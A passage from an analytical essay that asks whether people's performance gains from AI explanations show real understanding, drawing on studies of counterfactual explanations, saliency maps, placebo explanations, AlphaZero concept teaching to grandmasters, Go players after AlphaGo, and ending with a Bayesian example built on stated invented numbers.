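The last two rows seem to strongly support Tjoa and Guan. One group plays well but can't say which plants matter, and the other can say but plays less well. The plausible group scored significantly above the chance level of 2.5 (p = .005) and the closest group did not (p = .331), which seems to confirm this difference.

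But the difference between 3.21 and 2.85 was not significant (p = .255), so the fact that only one group cleared the threshold doesn't show that they knew different amounts. The closest group also did significantly better than chance when asked which plants were *irrelevant*, scoring 3.13 against the plausible group's 3.18. Anybody who knows which plants don't matter also knows which do, so it would be odd to conclude that these players lacked the knowledge. They may just have been reluctant to tick boxes. Three plants mattered in this version, so a player who ticked nothing would score 2 on the first question and 3 on the second.

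So the study shows a gain in performance without a detectable gain in stated knowledge, but it doesn't show that the better players knew less. Copying could explain part of this result, since a closest counterfactual differs only slightly from what the player has already chosen and is therefore easy to remember. Kuhl and colleagues similarly suggest that the larger changes in plausible counterfactuals may have put more mental load on players. The two groups gave similar ratings, averaging 3.70 and 3.64 on whether the feedback had helped.

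### Better and worse alternatives

Counterfactuals can also describe how things could have gone worse. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) recruited 161 people for a version with the same rule as the first study's easier experiment. One group saw "upward" counterfactuals, which described a better choice, another saw "downward" ones, which described a worse choice, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth group saw no explanations.

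This comparison bears on whether players were copying. Players can learn which plants matter from either a downward or an upward counterfactual. For example, if the shubs would have done worse with one leaf fewer of plant 2, plant 2 matters. But only an upward counterfactual gives players something worth copying. The upward group played best, and did better than the group without explanations from the fourth round on. The mixed group came second, and the downward group did no better than the group without explanations. Information about the plants apparently helped players little unless it came with a better choice.

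Kuhl and colleagues explain the result differently. They think that people who are trying to improve find it easier to use feedback about improvement, and that hearing how things could have been worse may make people complacent. The experiment can't separate these explanations from copying. But copying alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the counterfactuals that helped people play better also led to higher scores for stated knowledge. Out of a possible 10 points across both questions, the upward group scored 6.62, the mixed group 6.00 and the downward group 5.24, when random ticking would give 5. The difference between the upward and downward groups was significant.

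The highest score, 6.70, came from the group that had no explanations and played worst. Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to leaving "I do not know" answers out of the analysis. A relatively large share of this group had chosen that option, so the people who remained were probably the most knowledgeable. Excluding these answers is a particular problem in a study looking for people who can't explain their success, because it removes those people. The groups' ratings of the feedback didn't differ significantly, despite the large differences in how well they played.

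### Predicting a model without naming its rule

The Alien Zoo studies compare group averages, but Tjoa and Guan's doubt is about individuals. Group averages can't show whether the people who played well were the same people who ticked the right plants. To find out, researchers have to compare each person's performance with that person's answers.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an AI's decisions about time series, which are graphs of a quantity over time. The AI followed a known rule about peaks or troughs in a particular part of the graph. The researchers measured how many decisions each person predicted correctly, then asked the person to describe the rule in their own words, and classed each description as correct, incorrect or missing.

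Nearly everyone who could state the rule could also use it. Of the 14 people who described it correctly, 12 had correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions. But roughly a dozen others predicted that well while describing something else or nothing at all.

This is probably the closest thing to the case that Tjoa and Guan had in mind, though these people were good at predicting and hadn't necessarily improved because of an explanation. The evidence is also less clear than it looks. The researchers point out that a rule about unfamiliar graphs is hard to put into a few sentences. Someone who could have pointed to the right peak, or picked the rule from a list, might still have written nothing useful. Some who described "something else" may have noticed a different feature that usually goes with the real one, like the people in Dulany's experiment who said "rubies" after "emeralds".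 The coding could also overstate what people knew, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. The researchers treat the descriptions as an exploratory supplement to the prediction scores.

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment with three separate scores. Participants make their own predictions with help from a model that has systematic errors, answer five-option questions about how the model works, and identify the ranges of values where it goes wrong. The correct ranges are those where the model differs most from a second model trained on the full data, so participants can't find them from general knowledge of the subject alone. The three scores correspond closely to Chen and colleagues' distinction between understanding the task, the model and the model's errors. Somebody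 who does well on the first and badly on the other two has learned to make good predictions without learning much about the model.

### Describing a model without deciding better

An explanation can also do the opposite, giving people more to say without helping them do the task. For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning. One task was to compare two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains in photographs. The researchers had trained one of them on the wrong labels, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples and then mostly judged, for one new photograph at a time, which model was more likely to be right.

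Some participants saw saliency maps from Grad-CAM or another common method. Others saw an "oracle explanation", an artificial map drawn to reveal the answer as clearly as a saliency map could. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated which model was right. People without explanations answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. Those who saw the oracle maps during both training and testing got 75.6%, and those who saw them only during training got 72.2%, but neither improvement was significant.

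But when participants described how the models differed, 41.7% of those with oracle maps mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people describe a model without improving their decisions about individual cases.

The seven groups had only about six people each, so 16.7% is one person out of six and 41.7% is five out of twelve, a difference that could easily be chance. Also, only three of the twelve test photographs showed cars without a bus or train, so knowing about the cars settled few of the questions directly and might not have raised scores by much. Somebody could therefore understand an important fact about the model and hardly benefit from it on this test.

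In the study's second task, participants saw a photograph and the model's output, and had to say whether the output would change if part of the photograph were blurred. The most useful pattern to notice was that blurring never changed the output if the model had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this afterwards, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary saliency maps and 33.3% of those with oracle maps. The gap between the first two groups is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few people. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps suggested instead that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

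In this task, maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern without lowering their scores. People without explanations got 56.9% of the questions right, and the groups with maps ranged from 54.2% to 68.1%, with no significant differences. The people who had noticed the pattern should have done better than they did. Half of the photographs contained no bus or train, so somebody who used the pattern on those and guessed on the rest would have scored about 75%, assuming the model was usually right. Perhaps they noticed it too late to use it, since the researchers asked for descriptions only at the end. Or they may have been like the instructed participants in the sugar factory experiments, who knew how the system worked but didn't control it any better.

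A larger experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) had similar results. According to Kuhl and colleagues, explanations helped people using an imaginary support system for diabetes patients identify which features its advice depended on, and made the system seem easier to understand. But the explanations didn't improve people's performance on the task, and the researchers found no correlation between how understandable people thought the system was and any objective measure of their performance.

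### Asking people whether they understand

Performance and stated knowledge can each rise without the other, and many researchers also ask people whether they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding of an AI's decisions significantly higher when the usual charts came with an explanation written by a language model. They also trusted the AI more, and the higher ratings accounted for part of the increase in trust. This matters to a company that wants people to trust its product, but the ratings can't show whether people had learned anything. If they hadn't, the extra trust was a mistake.

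People overrate their understanding, a tendency that Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses. The illusion differs from having a skill that one can't put into words, because people under the illusion are sure they could explain how the thing works.

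Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested for an illusion of understanding in people who had received explanations of an AI model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that they found it, and that participants consistently rated their own understanding lower after being asked to apply it. The explanations covered single outputs, and Shymanski and colleagues add that non-experts were especially likely to get an illusion of understanding from them. That makes sense, because an explanation of one output can be clear without showing what the model will do next.

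*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers in 19 small studies with 950 people in all. In a typical task, participants saw a photograph and four possible outputs, each with its own explanation but with the category names hidden, and had to choose the correct output. They rated how well they understood the method after the researchers described it, after the task, and again after learning their scores, so the ratings show when felt understanding changes.

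On a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good, people's average confidence was 3.7 before the task, 3.8 after it and 3.5 once they had seen their scores. Only the drop after seeing the scores was significant, although many people had done badly on the task. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, people chose the correct output 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Several people said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

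The fall is small, and Kim and colleagues think that people may have lowered their ratings out of disappointment. The earlier ratings may also have been accurate, since participants were rating their understanding of the method. One of the four methods, ProtoTree, compares parts of a photograph with stored examples and follows a branching series of yes-or-no decisions. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how such a series works and could honestly say that they understood the method. But when they had to judge whether ProtoTree's outputs were right, they were correct 52.8% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

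People may also judge an explanation by how easily they can understand what it states. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants answered questions about information an explanation gave and information it left out. They found explanations easiest when they understood the stated information but did badly on questions about the omitted information. A full description of the model's structure left out less, but participants found it hard to understand and, surprisingly, not detailed enough. These ratings seem to measure how readable an explanation is, and readers may not notice that they are guessing what it leaves out.

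Felt understanding can be too low as well as too high. The 2022 survey mentions explanations that exposed a model's inner workings and improved people's objective understanding without significantly changing how well they thought they understood it. But most of the concern is about ratings that are too high. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people's ratings have consistently favoured ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative, although several studies found no objective improvement. In its new experiment, their objective benefit was again not significant. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved people's understanding of the model more, relative to a group that had no explanations.

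### Satisfied by a placebo

Placebo explanations are a good test of felt understanding because they contain nothing to understand. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, useful explanations improved people's choices more than placebos did. A useful explanation might be that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The corresponding placebo, that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", only restated the answer.

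The researchers asked for three kinds of rating on a seven-point scale. They concluded that the two groups' average satisfaction with the AI agent differed by less than half a point, though the result was only just significant (p = .048). Another rating, of whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios better, is closer to a measure of felt understanding. Useful explanations scored slightly higher on this than placebos, but not significantly (p = .091), and the researchers couldn't show that the ratings were equivalent either. The study therefore shows that placebos are about as satisfying as useful explanations, but not whether people feel they understand equally well.

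People who made smaller errors in the test did give the explanations more credit for helping them, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating. This may be because people can tell to some extent whether they have learned something. But participants saw their error and their bonus after every answer in the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so they may simply have judged the explanations by their scores, as the participants in HIVE seem to have done when they learned theirs. If so, the rating adds little to the performance measure it was supposed to supplement.

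*Quality Without Usefulness* reports a similar pattern, in which explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, and the mere presence of text caused the increase. But the confidence ratings came from language models acting as judges, so they aren't evidence of what people feel or understand.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), the same team that ran the pension study, taught human players two chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and in a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Players practised on up to ten puzzles and then tried five without help. When a player made a mistake during practice, an AI agent recommended the best move. For one group it added a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Another group got a placebo explanation for the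 same move, "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got only the recommendation.

The researchers scored each puzzle by the number of moves and seconds it took:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

In the test, players averaged scores of 0.129 after practising with useful explanations, 0.102 after practising with placebos and 0.110 after practising without explanations. For a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 48 and 41 seconds. Players who had practised with useful explanations scored significantly higher than those given placebos, but not significantly higher than those given no explanations. The result is less secure because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles, in which players had left the puzzle unfinished, taken over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes.

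During practice, the placebo group had done at least as well as the group with useful explanations (0.130 against 0.126), but its advantage disappeared once the agent stopped helping. Yet Shymanski and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in players' satisfaction with the practice or the agent, or in how much the explanations had seemed to help. If anything, players rated the useful explanations as slightly less helpful than the placebos. Even players' descriptions of themselves as beginners, intermediate players or experts showed no apparent relation to how well they played.

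These players could have improved by learning to look for forks and pins, or by becoming familiar with a certain kind of position without connecting it to either word. The trials didn't include a question to distinguish the two, but the researchers have since begun asking players to name the tactic in each test puzzle. A player guessing between two tactics will be right about half the time, so a few correct answers won't prove much. But a player who solves the puzzles and still can't tell a fork from a pin would be a good example of someone who has learned from an explanation and can't say what they learned.

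## Chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

Chess players can learn the names of tactics such as forks and pins as well as how to spot them, but a computer program may use ideas that nobody has named. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They gave the players no verbal explanations to repeat.

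### Finding a concept without naming it

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to explore how the game might continue and choose a line of play. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many familiar human concepts in the network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in the network that human players didn't already know.

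They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity. In the layers they searched, this activity, $z$, is a list of 16,384 numbers for each chess position. A direction, $v$, is a list of the same length. To measure how strongly a concept is present, they multiply each number in $z$ by the matching number in $v$ and add up the results, which gives $v \cdot z$.

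Nobody can label positions for a concept that nobody knows, so the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it rejected. If it chose a line because that line increases some concept, the concept should be at least as strong at every step $t$ of the chosen line (+) as at the same step of a rejected one (−):

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

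Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) at one step of the chosen line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) at the same step of the rejected line. The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition because 0.9 is more than 0.3, but (0, 0, 1) doesn't because 0.5 is less than 0.6. Schut and colleagues looked for directions that satisfy the condition and use few of the numbers. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves.

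This produced many directions, each representing a concept, and the researchers had to find out which were worth teaching. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrate it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

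The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and tried to reconstruct each concept from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Passing this test is evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, though some human players could still know it.

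Finally, they turned the positions that illustrate each concept into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The puzzles took the place of a verbal explanation. Chess teachers also give students sets of puzzles on one theme, but a teacher can usually name the theme.

### Three phases and four players

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move for each puzzle and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

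*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, says that the researchers asked players to spend two hours on the first phase, one hour on the second and two hours on the third. A player with 12 puzzles therefore had about five minutes to study each solution. All four did better afterwards:

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the 2023 version |
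|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The percentages look impressive, but they represent gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. Adding up the rows gives 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 51 after it. (The 2023 figure of 44% for the fourth player implies 7 of 16, which would make the second total 24 of 52.)

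Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes with this average, eight of them up and two down, must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence that it isn't due to chance is much weaker than the reported standard error would suggest.

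The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, but there were so few that one set could still have been easier by chance. The lack of a control group is a larger problem. The players might have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange solutions, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level search for such moves anyway. They could have checked by teaching some players one concept and testing them on another. They had made a similar comparison with the student network by training it on random positions.

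*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises another doubt. It suggests that strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. If so, the grandmasters may have failed the first puzzles because they can't calculate as far as AlphaZero, and the lesson may have taught them when to trust an idea they already had, which is useful but isn't a new concept.

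The score is also valid only if AlphaZero's move is the right one. In one puzzle, AlphaZero played a move that forces a draw. One player commented that "practically no one would play it", because other moves carry no risk and give a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer such moves. The player understood AlphaZero's move well enough to explain why a person should avoid it, but anyone who followed that explanation would have been marked wrong. In another puzzle, several moves were about equally good, which the researchers count as a shortcoming of their method.

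### What the players wrote

According to the 2023 version, the researchers marked a correct move as wrong if the player's comments contained incorrect reasoning. This partly addresses Tjoa and Guan's concern, but the rule didn't require players to identify the concept.

One player found AlphaZero's move in the first phase, a pawn advance, but missed part of the plan behind it. The plan was to bring the queen up behind the pawns and advance them slowly. The player wrote that the queen move "is nice, it didn't occur to me". In a later puzzle on the same concept, this player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player hadn't learned the concept. The first answer had still earned full marks, so a player can find the correct move and give sensible reasons for it while missing much of the idea the puzzle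 is supposed to test.

Conversely, players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that these players were overthinking and fell back on strategies they knew better. They may have learned to notice the right kind of move without learning to judge when it works. Or they may have listed several promising moves, as strong players do, with AlphaZero's among them. Telling these two explanations apart would require comparing how often the players mentioned AlphaZero's moves before and after the lesson.

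The most informative comments explain particular moves. In one puzzle, a player wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn by one square, then retreated the bishop to the square the player had chosen. The detour matters in one continuation, where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The trade leaves Black's king exposed and White better if the pawn has advanced, but it loses if the pawn is still on its starting square.

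After seeing the solution, the player explained that the advanced pawn makes one of Black's plans less effective and gives White a target for an attack. The player also described what Black could have done if White had played the natural move. This answers one of Grimm's what-if questions, though AlphaZero's lines had already shown much of the answer. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

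In the published comments, no player says what the puzzles on a concept have in common. One player describes a move as very interesting "with the concept in mind", but then discusses specific moves. The players might still have been able to state the concepts. Schut and colleagues asked for thoughts about each position, which, as Shanks and St. John would point out, is different from asking what the concept is. Schut and colleagues also withheld the players' individual solutions for privacy, so readers can see only selected comments. After the third phase, the researchers could have asked each player to describe the common idea, or to pick out further examples of it from a mixed set of positions.

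### Could the researchers state the concept?

Schut and colleagues had trouble stating the concepts too. They write that the concept in the bishop puzzle "seems to exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses" for longer-term goals, a description that would fit much good chess. They describe another concept as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples of a concept share, and that their method "does not provide a written description".

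Instead, they tried to relate each new concept to familiar ones. They used a statistical model to find which concepts tend to occur in the same positions, and linked those whose relationship was significant. The bishop puzzle's concept had its strongest links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The concept that the other player failed to learn was linked positively to active rooks and negatively to king safety. That fits the puzzles, in which AlphaZero advanced the pawns protecting its king or left the king in the centre.

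These links carry some information. When the researchers trained a student network on one concept, it improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. But the map contains 29% of all possible links, so a typical concept has many. Knowing that an idea is related to space and recapturing wouldn't help a player choose a move.

Perhaps no short description exists yet. Schut and colleagues observe that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, and that "a truly novel concept may require a new corresponding term". Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. Familiar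 words may therefore fit worst in the layers closest to the choice of a move, although those layers could also hold the same concepts in a form the test detected poorly.

But the players didn't find all of AlphaZero's ideas alien. One called its solution to a puzzle technically strong but "within [the] human perspective", and said they had chosen a sacrifice instead because they were "too emotional". If some of these ideas are new combinations of old ones, a long description in existing words might be enough to explain them.

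### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers much more data, but less detail about what players were thinking. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Unlike the measure in the chess study, this one doesn't penalise a player for finding a different but equally good move.

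The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game that first produced a sequence of play not found in the historical record. Before the superhuman programs, these novel moves lowered players' chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved, by 0.60 points.

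Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

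Together these tests make it very unlikely that players were only reciting sequences, but they don't rule out looser copying. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice might be its second choice, or another program's first choice. Players could also have learned general habits, such as preferring a certain shape in a certain kind of position, and applied them to new games without knowing why they work. The participants who learned that a classifier responds to snow did much the same. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation, and they had no record of the players' reasons.

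Similarly, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared professionals' moves before and after the arrival of a Go program. According to *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025), the published version covers nearly 750,000 moves and found that players made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI. We would expect this result whether players copied the strategies or understood them.

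The timing of the improvement may be more revealing. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that in an earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time that Leela Zero, a free and open-source Go program, appeared. Before then, most players could study only the games that AlphaGo had played. With Leela Zero on their own computers, they could try a different move and see how the program responded. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction to their chess lessons so that players can find out why AlphaZero rejected their ideas. But the Go players may have improved at that point only because more of them had access to good moves to copy.

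### New words for what machines have learned

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to refer to each other's concepts. One of their examples is the chess study, which Kim also worked on. Chess players have words like "fork" because describing the arrangement of pieces every time would be tedious, and words for what AlphaZero has learned should be useful for the same reason. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee surprised human experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say the general idea behind it is still not understood.

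One objection to coining new words is that people can describe new things by combining existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may always be possible, but someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but a weaker one that people can't understand AI without them. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. If Schut and colleagues had called the idea in the bishop puzzle a "zorn", the players could have reported that they were looking for zorns, but nobody would have known much more about what they had learned.

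In a later experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to a small language model. For each word, they gave the model examples of one kind of answer, such as single-sentence answers, and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word until using it in a request produced that kind of answer. Then they asked the model what the word meant. To check the model's description, they used it in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

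Across seven concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change, and the model's descriptions of them produced 83%. But the descriptions sometimes missed what the model had learned. One word produced all of the intended overuse of "like", while the model's description of that word produced only 32% of it. Similarly, in the experiments with strings of letters, people judged the strings better than anyone could by following the rules those people wrote down.

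A description can also work for machines without meaning anything to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked a model for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on a different, larger model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. If performance is the test, "lack" is a fairly good explanation of the new word for a language model.

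*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives the computer scientist Donald Michie's 1988 distinction between weak, strong and ultra-strong learning programs. A weak program improves its predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches it to people, who show that they have understood by using it correctly. Michie expected the explicit statement to come before the teaching, but the chess study tried to teach grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned without one.

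*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English and suggests that this could help people learn from them faster. But people don't necessarily learn a strategy from a fluent account of it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy (a way of choosing which examples to ask about).

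*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes teaching through conversation instead. A model would give a person examples of a superhuman chess concept and make up quizzes to find the gaps in their understanding. The person would then predict how the concept applies to new positions. This would test recognition of the concept more directly than the grandmasters' puzzles did, because the person wouldn't also have to find the best move. They still wouldn't have to say what the concept is.

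## What a failure to articulate implies for performance as the measure

The grandmasters solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles after their lesson, but in the published comments none of them states what the puzzles on a concept have in common. If the players couldn't state it, Tjoa and Guan would call the interpretability questionable. Premise 2 of the reasoning behind their proposal is that people who improve through an explanation have understood it. Whether the interpretability is questionable depends on that premise and on how strong a claim one takes it to be.

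### Proof of understanding, or evidence of it

At its strongest, the premise means that a gain is sufficient for understanding, so everyone who improves has understood. Someone might also think that a gain is necessary, so everyone who understands will improve. Tjoa and Guan rely on something like this when they rank algorithms, because they treat a smaller gain as a sign of less understanding. A more modest view is that a gain is evidence, which makes understanding more likely but doesn't prove it.

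People who improve but can't say why are a counterexample to treating a gain as sufficient for understanding only if a person who can't state reasons hasn't understood. The orrery gives us good reason to doubt that. A better counterexample is somebody who improves when there was nothing to understand. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to a model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10.

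People can use a genuine explanation without understanding it. The students who predicted a model's output by adding up coloured bars didn't need to know what any of the bars stood for. A defender of the premise could fairly reply that random highlights aren't an explanation, so nobody improved "through an explanation", but that reply doesn't apply to the bars.

The reply also requires researchers to show that a gain came from what the explanation conveyed about the model, and they can easily get this wrong. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment based on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. People who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score, though most believed the highlights helped. A method designed for the task did improve decisions.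 It highlighted similar passages in the two documents and conveyed nothing about the model, yet it would come first if the methods were ranked by performance gain.

People can also understand an explanation without performing better. The instructed participants in the sugar factory experiments could answer more questions about the system but controlled it no better. People may also have no room to improve. Chen and Talwalkar report that three popular explanation methods didn't help professional fraud analysts make better decisions than they made with the model's score alone. That is a good reason not to use the explanations, but the analysts may still have understood them.

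Guo and colleagues propose estimating the room for improvement in advance. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of all the available information. Let $R_X$ be this person's average score when they know the details of each case, and $R_\varnothing$ their score when they know only how common each outcome is. The value of using the details well is then

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing.$$

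In an example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5 either way. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate $\Delta$ at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the details. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, a failure to improve is almost no evidence about understanding.

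Even a large $\Delta$ doesn't help if people already use the details well. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little information beyond what people's own judgments already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

So the experiments show that a performance gain is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding an explanation. A gain may still be evidence of understanding, but the experiments don't show how strong that evidence is.

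### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 doctors have used saliency maps for a month. Forty of them understand why the model gives its outputs, and 60 don't. (All the numbers here are invented.) Of the 40 who understand, 36 have improved at diagnosis. Of the 60 who don't, 36 have also improved, because they copied the model, looked where the map pointed or had more practice. If a researcher knows only that a particular doctor has improved, the chance that she understands is 36 in 72, or 50%. It was 40% before the researcher knew that, so the improvement is only weak evidence that she understands.

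Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds. If $U$ means that the doctor understands, $\bar U$ that she doesn't, and $G$ that she has improved, then

$$\frac{P(U \mid G)}{P(\bar U \mid G)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\bar U)} \times \frac{P(G \mid U)}{P(G \mid \bar U)} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.$$

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. The formula uses how much more common such gains are among people who understand than among people who don't, not the size of the doctor's gain. Here, such gains are only one and a half times as common among people who understand.

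The researcher now asks the 72 doctors who improved to explain the model's outputs. The 42 who fail include 12 of the 36 who understand and 30 of the 36 who don't. The other 6 who don't understand give explanations plausible enough to pass. If a doctor improved but couldn't explain the outputs, the chance that she understands falls to 12 in 42, or 29%, which is lower than before anybody measured her performance. With these numbers, Tjoa and Guan's doubt is justified.

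But the result depends on the quality of both tests. Suppose the researcher asks a worse question, so that 27 of the 36 doctors who understand fail to answer it. Or suppose the researcher uses a stricter performance test, on which only 6 of the 60 doctors who don't understand improve. The chances are then as follows:

| Performance test | Question | Chance of understanding after a gain | After a gain and a failure to explain |
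|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Good | 50% | 29% |
| Loose | Poor | 50% | 47% |
| Strict | Good | 86% | 71% |
| Strict | Poor | 86% | 84% |

A doctor who passes a strict performance test but can't explain anything is still more likely than not to understand. If the question meant to elicit her explanation was poor, her failure to answer is only weak evidence that she doesn't understand.

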